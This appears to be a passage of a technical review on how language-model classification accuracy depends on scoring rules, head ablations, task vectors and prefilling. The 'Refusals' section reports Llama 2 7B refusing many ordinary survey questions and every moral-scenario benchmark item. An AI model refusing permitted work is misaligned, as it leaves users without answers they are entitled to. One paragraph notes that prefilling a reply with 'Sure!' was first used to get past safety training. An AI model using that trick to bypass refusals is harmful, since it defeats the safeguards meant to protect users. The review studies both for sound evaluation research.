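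Better choices don't prove that the model learned from the demonstrations' labels. Krishna Kumar's largest gain was on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%, but it also rose to 71.6% when every demonstration had the wrong label. The demonstrations may have raised accuracy by correcting a general preference for one answer, without teaching the model anything about paraphrase.

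Constrained decoding also rules out invalid answers. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used it on five datasets with 6 to 151 labels. With a version of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. None of this gain came from fewer invalid answers. But in the dataset with 151 labels, ten demonstrations can show at most ten of them, so some of the gain may have come from seeing more of the label names.

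Bertsch and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on the dataset with 151 labels, this time without a mask. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling as they added demonstrations. They attribute at least some of the earlier improvement to the models learning more about the label set.

When Long and colleagues used the five training examples most similar to each test item as demonstrations, the discrimination term rose from 0.9 to 4.2 points for ChatGPT and from 0.4 to 4.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The share of newly valid answers hardly changed. The models tended to repeat the labels of the similar examples, which were often correct for the test item too.

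A model can also give valid answers while classifying at close to chance level. In *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that accept images classified pictures of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. When the prompt didn't name the labels, 88% to 100% of the answers were invalid. Naming the labels and the answer format cut this to zero for three of the models, but their average recall, the share of each class that they identified, stayed close to the chance level of 10%.

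Recent models can show a similar split on numerical ratings. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tests whether models can predict how well a reading question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Four demonstrations raised the correlation between GPT-5.5's predictions and the real values from 0.13 to 0.26 over all questions, but the correlation among questions for the same proficiency level fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model the usual range of values and how they vary by level, but not how to compare questions at the same level.

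### Random English words as labels

Label words in demonstrations help partly by making the model produce them, but an older experiment shows that they also affect which label ranks first. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used restricted scoring throughout, so every prediction came from the label set.

In the paper's best-known test, Min and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random labels from the same set. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Long and colleagues suggest that this is because wrongly labeled demonstrations still teach the model to produce valid labels. In their own experiments, wrong labels barely changed the share of newly valid answers, which for ChatGPT was 18.3% with wrong labels and 18.7% with correct ones. But that effect can't explain the scores in Min and colleagues, because restricted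 scoring gives no credit for producing a valid label.

Min and colleagues then replaced the labels with random English words. In demonstrations from financial news, for example, "neutral" and "positive" might become "wave" and "unanimity". At test time they still compared the probabilities of the real labels. Texts and labels were paired at random in both versions, so the difference between their results measures the effect of showing the real label words.

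The result depended on how the model made its prediction. A direct model computes the probability of each label given the text, as elsewhere in this report. Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower with random words than with random labels from the real set. A channel model instead computes the probability of the text given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Channel models lost only 0 to 2 points, and sometimes gained.

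Invalid answers can't have caused the direct models' loss. A more likely cause is that the real labels no longer appeared in the prompt, so the evaluator was comparing words the model was unlikely to write. The ranking of those words may then have depended more on how common each one is in general. Channel models avoid this problem because they don't have to predict a label. The two papers therefore use "label space" differently. Long and colleagues use it for the gain from answering within the label set, while Min and colleagues measure how seeing the label words changes the choice among them.

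Kossen and colleagues point out that 16 demonstrations are few and that random labels have a larger effect with longer prompts and larger models. They also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. With demonstrations, Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Since the label words give no information about either person's writing style, the models must have learned the distinction from the examples.

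### Nonsense labels and one-sided demonstrations

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, measured the probabilities behind such effects in base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". Each prompt has eight demonstrations.

In one condition, Liu labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to these five words together, and less than 0.2% to "dog" when that was the right answer. When every demonstration had the label "foo", it received more than 92%. Under unrestricted scoring, accuracy with nonsense labels would be close to zero.

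Liu's measure of accuracy compares only the labels, so it counts an item about a dog as correct if "dog" is more probable than "cat". With nonsense labels, it would compare two tokens that the model almost never produces. Accuracy could still be high, low or near chance, and we can't tell which from the tiny probability of "dog".

Another of Liu's experiments shows that models can rank such improbable labels accurately. The task had four labels ("dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish"). Without demonstrations, three models gave the correct label at most 0.2% of their probability on average, but their restricted accuracy was between 80% and 95%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

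This experiment also tests most directly whether demonstrations teach the model to classify. With eight demonstrations that covered the labels evenly, Pythia-1B's average probability for the correct label rose from almost zero to 33%, but its restricted accuracy went from 80% to 78%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the probability rose from 0.2% to 56%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 78%. The demonstrations made these two models much more likely to answer with a label but didn't make them better at choosing the right one. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved on both measures, with its probability for the correct label rising from 0.1% to 82% and its accuracy from the 80s to 92%. However, the task was very easy and had only 20 test items, so the results may not carry over to tasks that a model can't already do.

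Leaving a label out of the demonstrations hurt the ranking. When the examples covered only cats, birds and fish, restricted accuracy on items about dogs fell to 1% for Pythia-1B and 44% for Llama-3.2-1B. This supports the suspicion that missing labels also hurt the ranking in the experiments with 10 to 1,000 demonstrations, where short prompts must have left out most of the labels in the larger label sets.

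When all the demonstrations in Liu's experiment had the label "cat", accuracy on items about dogs fell to between 0% and 12% in all six models, and to 0% in four of them. The models answered "cat" whatever the description said. In a check with three Pythia models and five prompt formats, "cat" had a probability above 0.88. These answers were wrong but were still valid labels, so the low accuracy has a different cause from the zero that nonsense labels would produce under unrestricted scoring.

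The score is 0% instead of the usual chance level of 50% because the test included only dogs. Liu left out the cats because automatic correct answers on them would have hidden the effect. The result therefore shows a fixed preference for one label, which restricted scoring does not remove.

Liu also found that replacing the last of the eight "cat" demonstrations with a correctly labeled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same change at the start of the prompt had no effect. The model may have gone back to using the descriptions, but because Liu tested only dogs, a model that repeated the most recent label would also have scored 100%.

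## Experiments that alter the model's internal activity

Some researchers look for the parts of the network that make demonstrations work. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that the last step converts into logits. Each layer contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's hidden state. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, or vector, to the hidden state. Researchers compute a task vector from the model's activity on prompts with demonstrations, to test whether the vector can replace the demonstrations.

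### How removing a head can hide a correct ranking

Each head adds its output to the hidden state, so it can raise or lower the logit of any token. Suppose demonstrations before the film review activate two heads. Head A adds 2.00 to the logits of both labels. Head B adds 0.75 to the logit of "positive" and subtracts 0.75 from the logit of "negative". The logits in the table are invented.

| Heads | "The" | "positive" | "negative" | Top token |
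|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 5.00 | 6.49 | 5.39 | positive |
| A removed | 5.00 | 4.49 | 3.39 | The |
| B removed | 5.00 | 5.74 | 6.14 | negative |

Removing either head makes the answer wrong under unrestricted scoring. Under restricted scoring, only removing head B does, because "positive" still leads "negative" by 1.10 without head A.

Interventions are especially likely to produce invalid outputs because they can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) replace a head's output with its average over many prompts instead of zero, although their findings also held with zeros.

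### Removing two groups of heads

Yang and colleagues looked for separate heads responsible for A and B. They use the name "task recognition" heads for those that make the label words likely, and "task learning" heads for those that favor the correct label over the others. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and repeated the tests on five other models with up to 34 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight demonstrations. The seven datasets covered film-review sentiment (two datasets), subjectivity, question type, and whether one sentence follows from another (three datasets).

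Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. Yang and colleagues scored each one for task recognition and task learning, then removed the top 3% (about 30 heads) of one type at a time. Removing the task-recognition heads caused the drop in valid outputs mentioned earlier, from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the valid-output rate by only about 10%. The pattern was similar when they removed from 1% to 10% of the heads.

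The appendix doesn't state how they chose each prediction, but a valid-output rate below 100% is possible only if predictions can fall outside the label set. In a companion paper, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the same three researchers and a fourth state that they use unrestricted scoring.

The result for the task-learning heads is good evidence that they help the model choose between labels. About 10% of the outputs became invalid, which can explain at most about 10 points of the lost accuracy. If the 30% drop in accuracy is in percentage points, restricted accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. If it is a relative drop from, say, 80%, the loss is 24 points and restricted accuracy fell by at least about 14. Yang and colleagues expected accuracy to move towards the average chance level of 40.48%.

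The result for the task-recognition heads is much weaker evidence about the ranking. With 80% of the outputs invalid, restricted accuracy could be up to 80 points higher than unrestricted accuracy. Ablation may have left restricted accuracy unchanged, as in the invented test of 1,000 items, or lowered it to the level of guessing. The decomposition by Long and colleagues leaves the same question open. Yang and colleagues don't report restricted accuracy after ablation, though they could compute it from the same logits without running the model again.

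The missing best-label accuracy matters even more in a test of whether the heads carry over between tasks. Yang and colleagues chose task-recognition heads on film reviews and removed them on other datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy and the valid-output rate both fell to nearly zero on two datasets whose labels are words such as "true" and "false", so these results don't show how the models ranked the labels.

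### Towards the labels and between them

The two head scores are based on how the model's last step computes logits from the hidden state. A token's logit is higher the further the hidden state points in the direction of that token's row in the final matrix. With two labels, the two rows define a plane. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in this plane. The task-learning score measures how far that part points from the wrong label towards the correct one, relative to its length. Task-recognition heads therefore move the hidden state towards the label words, while task-learning heads move it from one label towards the other.

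The scores don't separate the two roles completely. The plane includes the direction from one label to the other, so a head that only favors "positive" over "negative" also gets a task-recognition score. The groups shared few heads, but removing the task-recognition heads could still have damaged the ranking somewhat.

An older method ranks attention heads by how much they raise the logit of the correct label. Yang and colleagues found that most of the heads it selects raise the logits of all the labels together. Removing task-learning heads should reduce the model to guessing among the labels, but removing the selected heads didn't. The correct label's logit is therefore as poor a measure as its probability of how well the model distinguishes between labels.

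In intact models, Yang and colleagues applied the final matrix to the hidden state at every layer and calculated two average logit gaps. The gap between the correct label and the wrong ones became positive after only a few layers. The gap between the best label and the best other token was strongly negative at first and became positive much later. For many layers in between, the hidden state therefore favored the correct label over the wrong ones on average, while a token that was not a label had the highest logit.

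They also removed the top three heads of each type in every layer and measured the hidden states again. Without the task-learning heads, the gap between the labels collapsed. The hidden state no longer moved towards the plane of the label words when the task-recognition heads were removed. The label gap is the closest the paper comes to a restricted score after ablation. But a few easy items can make the average gap large, so it doesn't give the share of items on which the correct label scores highest among the labels.

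### Digits and reversed labels

When the demonstrations used digits as labels, such as "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive", removing the task-recognition heads had little effect on accuracy. This indirect evidence suggests that the model could still tell the classes apart without those heads when it answered in digits. However, ranking "1" above "0" isn't the same as ranking "positive" above "negative", and the model may have learned the digit labels from the demonstrations in another way.

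Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that the model could still see the possible labels but could not learn which texts they belonged to. Removing the task-learning heads then made hardly any difference, while removing the task-recognition heads was as harmful as before. When the texts were readable but the labels were reversed, removing the task-learning heads raised accuracy. This supports the view that these heads pass on how the demonstrations pair texts with labels, even when the pairing is wrong.

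### Steering without demonstrations

Yang and colleagues built a task vector by averaging each selected head's output over 50 prompts with eight demonstrations and adding up the averages. They then added this vector to the last token's hidden state, halfway through the network, on prompts without demonstrations. Vectors from task-recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with demonstrations, while those from task-learning heads helped less. Yang and colleagues conclude that models do badly without demonstrations mainly because they fail to recognize the task, which here means they don't answer with a label.

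The two Qwen models were exceptions, as both kinds of vector worked about equally well on them. Their accuracy without demonstrations was already above 20%, much higher than the other models', so they probably had less to gain from producing more labels.

Kwon and colleagues tested task vectors under restricted scoring. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets, where guessing would score about 34%.

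| Method | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63.5% |
| Function vector, built from head outputs | 66.8% |
| One fixed vector, added at the last layer | 55.7% |
| Vector calculated separately for each item | 75.5% |
| Up to 30 demonstrations | 82.7% |

Without demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's restricted accuracy was 63.5% here, while its unrestricted accuracy in the experiments by Yang and colleagues seems to have been below 20%. Four datasets appear in both papers, and its restricted accuracy on those averaged 69.4%. If its unrestricted accuracy averaged below 20% over Yang and colleagues' seven datasets, it averaged at most 35% on these four, even if it scored zero on the other three. So h would have been at least 34 points if the set-ups were the same. The prompts differed slightly, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The gap is strong evidence that the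 model fails without demonstrations mostly because it doesn't produce labels.

Demonstrations also raised restricted accuracy by 19 points, so they must have improved the choice of label too, or at least corrected a general preference for one label.

Like function vectors, the vectors that Yang and colleagues built are sums of average head outputs. Under restricted scoring, they added only 3.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Llama 2 13B. Most of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B came from one dataset, TREC. The two papers chose the heads differently and used different numbers of demonstrations, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. But a vector that mainly makes labels more likely would produce this pattern, with a large gain under unrestricted scoring and a small one under restricted scoring.

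The fixed vector is the clearest case. Adding the same vector just before the final matrix adds the same amount to a token's logit on every item:

new logit of v = old logit of v + constant for v.

Such a vector can lift both labels above "The" and shift the balance between them, but its effect doesn't depend on the text. Here it lowered restricted accuracy by nearly 8 points, presumably by shifting the balance the wrong way. Under unrestricted scoring, the same vector might have seemed to improve accuracy greatly. This argument doesn't cover vectors added halfway through the network, because later layers can change their effect from item to item.

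Restricted scoring, by contrast, can miss a drop in the total probability of the labels. Kwon and colleagues judge a task vector partly by how closely its rescaled label probabilities match those from demonstrations. If "positive" has 75% of the total label probability in both cases, the match is perfect, even if that total is 0.99 with demonstrations and 0.01 with the vector. A vector could therefore do very well on this measure even though the model almost never writes a label.

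The result was different when models wrote their answers. Yang and colleagues asked models for a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, and had another model rate the results from 0 to 10. Vectors from task-learning heads led to higher ratings than those from task-recognition heads. In one sample, Llama 3 8B only repeated the instruction when given a task-recognition vector, but wrote a short favorable review when given a task-learning vector. The rating depended on both whether the text was a film review and whether it had the right sentiment, so a higher rating could come from attempting the task more often, matching the requested sentiment better, or both.

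### What a trained classifier can recover

The companion paper looks for information about the classes in the hidden states. Yang and colleagues removed the top 10% of induction heads in Llama 2 70B. These heads find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what came next, which is usually a label in a prompt with demonstrations. Accuracy fell from 80.57% to 2.50%, but only to 79.13% when they removed the same number of other heads at random. Guessing among the labels would do far better than 2.50% on any of the six datasets, so most of the outputs were probably not valid labels.

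They then trained a simple classifier on half of the hidden states and tested it on the other half. Removing the induction heads hardly changed its accuracy, so the hidden states still differed between the classes. The trained classifier also did almost as well without demonstrations in the prompt as with them, although the model's own accuracy was about 80 points lower without them.

A trained classifier is more powerful than restricted scoring, though. It can use whatever direction best separates the classes, and it can correct a constant preference for one of them. Restricted scoring with two labels has to use the fixed direction between their rows in the final matrix. The paper's proof about accuracy implies that

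unrestricted accuracy ≤ restricted accuracy ≤ accuracy of the best possible linear separation.

A high score for the trained classifier is therefore compatible with high restricted accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Removing the induction heads also made the classes harder to separate along the direction between the labels, so restricted accuracy probably fell too, though it may have stayed well above 2.50%.

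Removing a different group of heads, those that attend to the previous token, reduced the model's accuracy to 33.11% and also made the trained classifier worse. The classifier's decline is better evidence that the model became less able to tell the classes apart, because it doesn't depend on which words the model writes.

### Scoring rules in related studies

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, chose unrestricted scoring to test whether a model gives the intended kind of answer when its output isn't limited to the labels. In their example, a model that should give a person's gender outputs "President" after the prompt "Donald Trump, label:". Restricted scoring would hide this behavior. The table compares the scoring rules in the five papers.

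| Study | Prediction chosen from | What a change in accuracy can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, on two groups of heads | Whole vocabulary | More or fewer labels, or a new ranking; the valid-output rate helps to separate these |
| Yang and colleagues, companion paper | Whole vocabulary | The same two causes; the trained classifier gives a partial check |
| Cho and colleagues | Whole vocabulary | Either cause |
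| Yin and Steinhardt | No label set described | Either cause |
| Kwon and colleagues | Label set only | A new ranking; changes in label production are invisible |

None of the five appears to report both restricted accuracy and the valid-output rate after an intervention.

An experiment by Cho and colleagues shows why both scores would help. They trained a filter that keeps only a small part of the hidden state, so that Llama 3.2 1B would answer "positive" or "negative" without demonstrations. They then tried retraining one half of the filter to make the model answer "A" or "B" instead. Accuracy was 84% when they retrained the half that writes back into the hidden state, and 0% when they retrained the half that reads from it. Always answering "A" would get about 50%, so at 0% the model had either reversed nearly every label or, more plausibly, kept writing other words, in which case it may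 still have ranked "A" and "B" correctly.

Cho and colleagues also identified "denoising heads", which they believe remove information irrelevant to the task. Removing these heads lowered Llama 3.2 1B's average accuracy on six datasets from 71.0% to 55.0%, while removing random heads lowered it to 67.3%. When no demonstration had the correct label, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy from 14.5% to 1.1%, while removing random heads lowered it to 10.7%.

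The score was already well below chance, at 14.5%, before Cho and colleagues removed anything. As in Liu's experiment with only "cat" demonstrations, the model may often have repeated a label it had seen, which is a valid but wrong answer. After the removal, it may have made more of these errors or started to write unrelated words. Cho and colleagues take the near-zero score as a sign that almost nothing besides denoising heads and induction heads supports learning from demonstrations. But the model could also score near zero if it kept some ability to rank the labels but no longer wrote the right one.

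Yin and Steinhardt reach a different conclusion about induction heads. They tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters with ten demonstrations, and found that removing the heads that contribute most to function vectors reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place.

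The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. Yang and colleagues identify them on the classification prompts in both of their papers, and in the one on the two groups of heads, they score each head by how strongly it attends to the demonstrations' labels. Heads chosen this way are more likely to be the ones that make the model answer with a label.

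Which heads seem most important also depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt also recorded how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a document than the 50th, which earlier researchers had used as a measure of learning from context. On this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in most of the larger models, the reverse of the result for accuracy. Switching between unrestricted and restricted scoring could also reorder the heads, since a head that makes all the labels more likely without favoring the correct one would seem important only under unrestricted scoring.

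## Comparisons with the answer the model goes on to write

The experiments on attention heads, like most of the earlier ones, score the model only at the position directly after the prompt. An instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure!" or "The correct answer is" and give its label several tokens later, or refuse to answer. Either scoring rule can then give a result that differs from the answer a user would read.

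### Two ways the first token can mislead

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures. In first-token misalignment, the top token is an invalid output, such as "The" in the film review. In first-token misinterpretation, the top token looks like a label but has another role in the sentence, as when a reply begins "A possible answer could be C". Both rules would record this reply as "A" and count it as a valid output.

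The top token can be mistaken for a label. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 64 prompts that contained a multiple-choice question. The top token was "A" on 49 of them, and each time it began a remark such as "A clever question!"

Cappelletti and colleagues check for this problem by counting the different tokens that come second in a model's replies. If "A" is meant as a label, a full stop or the end of the reply should usually follow, so few different tokens should come second. Phi-4 14B had a valid-output rate of only 10.7% on MMLU, and their published ratio implies that about 84 different tokens followed those labels. This suggests that many of the "labels" were ordinary words, but it doesn't show how many, because each different token is counted once, however often it occurs.

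### The best-scoring letter and the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often restricted scoring at the first token disagrees with the written answer. They tested three Llama 2 chat models, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They trained a classifier on hand-labeled replies to identify the choice in each written survey answer. It was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for a simple search for an option letter.

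On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. The rate fell to 13.3% for the 70B version. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for most of them but didn't remove it.

Showing the model an example of the answer format often made its best-scoring letter less likely to match its written answer. When the example ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's best-scoring letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

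On MMLU, which has right answers, the results were as follows.

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of best-scoring letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

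The two methods differ much less in accuracy than in their individual answers. For Llama 2 7B, they disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. Both methods must have been wrong on many of those questions, or their errors must have partly offset each other. Given these figures, the written answer could have been the only correct one on up to 29% of all the questions, and the best-scoring letter on up to 23%.

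These models are old, and the disagreement can disappear in newer ones. Guo and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters questions about 240 passages, with the instruction "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The models wrote a letter in 719 of the 720 replies, and it was always the letter with the highest score.

### Refusals

Some of the disagreement came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused to answer 51.4% of the survey questions, either by choosing a "Refused" option or by declining in its own words. An evaluator who compares only the option letters records an opinion even when the model would have declined to give one.

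The same thing happened on MMLU. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one subject, moral scenarios, so its written accuracy there was zero. That score accurately describes what a user would get, but it isn't evidence that the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To test that, an evaluator needs the letter scores, although those alone would hide the refusals. The hate-speech tests that Long and colleagues dropped for Llama 2 raise the same problem for ordinary classification.

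Refusals can also distort other measures. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), tests for bias toward particular letters by comparing how often a model is right when the correct answer is A, B, C or D. On moral scenarios, Llama 2 7B's written answers scored as perfectly unbiased because their accuracy was zero for every letter.

### Changing the order of the options

In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested whether written answers are also more stable by shuffling the options of MMLU questions and measuring how much each model's choice varied. Their measure, entropy, is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly between two. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the best-scoring letter and the second is for the written answer.

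| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy | Entropy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2%, 50.8% | 0.87, 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9%, 43.1% | 1.04, 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2%, 47.6% | 0.96, 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2%, 53.6% | 0.52, 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than the best-scoring answers for the three models with high disagreement, and equally stable for Mistral. The pattern was similar when the researchers added typos or swapped words in the question. Adding three options, such as "I don't know", changed the best-scoring answer on up to nearly 70% of the questions, far more often than it changed the written answer.

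Researchers often adjust the letter scores to offset a model's preference for certain letters. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers still showed less of this preference than the adjusted scores did.

Part of the written answers' advantage in stability comes from which token the researchers scored. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter it chose was the third token. Scoring that token made Gemma's choices slightly more stable, though still less stable than its written answers. Refusals probably account for another part, at least for Llama 2 7B, because a model that refuses a question in every order of the options counts as perfectly consistent.

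The written answers aren't a perfect standard either. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B's written answers are 41.0% accurate in the first paper and 43.1% accurate in the follow-up, although its best-scoring letter is equally accurate in both.

### Starting the reply for the model

An evaluator can make the label come first by writing the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the next token. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks.

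Prefilling raised average restricted accuracy for every model, by 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B). The table shows MMLU results with and without prefilling.

| Model | Valid outputs | Unrestricted accuracy | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 6.4% → 64.0% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 99.2% | 0% → 71.4% | 33.9% → 72.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 61.7% → 66.1% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
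| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 8.9% → 37.0% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without prefilling, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 scored very low under unrestricted scoring, but for different reasons. Phi-4 rarely started with a letter, yet it ranked the letters well, and h was 67.5 points. Gemma 2 started every reply with "The" and ranked the letters at that position not much better than guessing.

The two kinds of accuracy can't come from exactly the same set-up. For Llama 3.1 8B with prefilling, they differ by 4.4 points, but only 0.7% of the outputs were invalid, and h can't be larger than 0.7%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

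Instructing the model to answer only with one of the options sometimes works nearly as well as prefilling. This instruction raised Gemma 2's restricted accuracy on MMLU to 70.2%. But it lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it slightly, to 66.0%.

Prefilling can also make results worse. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, it cut Ministral's valid-output rate from 94.3% to 71.5% and its unrestricted accuracy from 71.9% to 56.7%, while restricted accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

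The wording of the opening seems to matter little, since ten versions gave similar results in most cases. The largest exceptions are probably due to an error in the main table, which seems to have swapped two models' scores on RACE, a reading test. The table lists 73.4% for Phi-4 and 87.3% for Zephyr 7B, but their averages over the ten versions are 87.2% and 73.4%.

Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models write full answers and had other models match each one to an option. First-token accuracy with prefilling was usually at least as high as full-answer accuracy. The main exceptions were ARC Challenge and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, where writing out some reasoning probably helps. These results compare overall accuracy, not individual answers. The matching models also had to choose one of the options, so they couldn't record a refusal.

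The main objection to prefilling is that it changes the behavior under study. Prefilling began as a way to get around safety training, because a model whose reply starts with "Sure! Here's the answer:" is less likely to refuse. With prefilling, an evaluator can't measure how often a model would refuse, explain itself first or reason its way to a different answer. That matters in a test of what users will see, though it may not in a test of whether the model can tell the classes apart.

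The inserted words might also influence which label the model picks. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 often followed the inserted text but sometimes returned to its usual answer. When asked, it identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and it never flagged text it had written itself. A neutral opening such as "The correct option is:" doesn't argue for any label, so it should have a much weaker effect.

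### A forecast that answers the wrong question

In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, restricted scoring produced plausible numbers while the model was answering a different question. The model reads a passage and writes a note of at most 32 words. It then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage using only the note, and finally predicts whether that answer is right. The prompt for the prediction contains the note, the question and a request to estimate how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the forecast is their average, weighted by their rescaled probabilities.

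The quoted question ends with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and the models tend to follow that instruction first. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave "A" almost all of the probability and gave the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Its full reply was "A", followed by "50" on the next line. Restricted scoring at the first token excluded the "A" and computed a forecast only from the probabilities of the five numbers.

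Label mass was measured on 64 questions, using the first token of each permitted number. The prefilled opening, called an "answer stem", was "Out of 100 such readers, about".

| Model | Median label mass | Top token is A, B, C or D | Median label mass with answer stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 1.000 |
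| Phi-3 mini | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.000003 | 47% | 0.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.89 |

When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, the three Qwen3 models stopped answering with letters. A second problem affected Mistral and Falcon, whose prompts ended without the space that should come before a number, so the most probable token was often a space or a line break. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so their first-token scores were identical.

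A test on 240 passages compared the forecasts with the models' actual answers. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average for the three Qwen3 models was 0.493 without the answer stem and 0.615 with it. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.045 to 0.199, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

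Despite the high label mass, the forecasts were poor. Their average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from predicting 50% every time.

The models' written forecasts were even less informative. Their AUC averaged 0.536 over four models, including Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.613 for the probabilities after the answer stem. Qwen3 14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its forecasts gave almost no information about which answers were right.

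### Low label mass with a good ranking

The same paper describes a case where restricted scoring works even though the labels get very little of the probability. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library for measuring models' uncertainty, shows a model a question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". It then takes the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. But the Qwen3 models usually wrote a letter or an opening parenthesis instead.

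Guo and colleagues tested this confidence score on 500 MMLU questions and 500 from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The table gives the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" compared with "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" compared with "B", after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The combined probability of "True" and "False" on MMLU had a median of about one ten-billionth or less, yet comparing the two worked about as well as moving to a better position. The raw probability of "True" failed because it also depends on their combined probability, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. In the forecasting test, however, the rescaled scores were no better than guessing until the researchers added the stem. Label mass was very low in both cases, so it couldn't show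 which ranking was useful.

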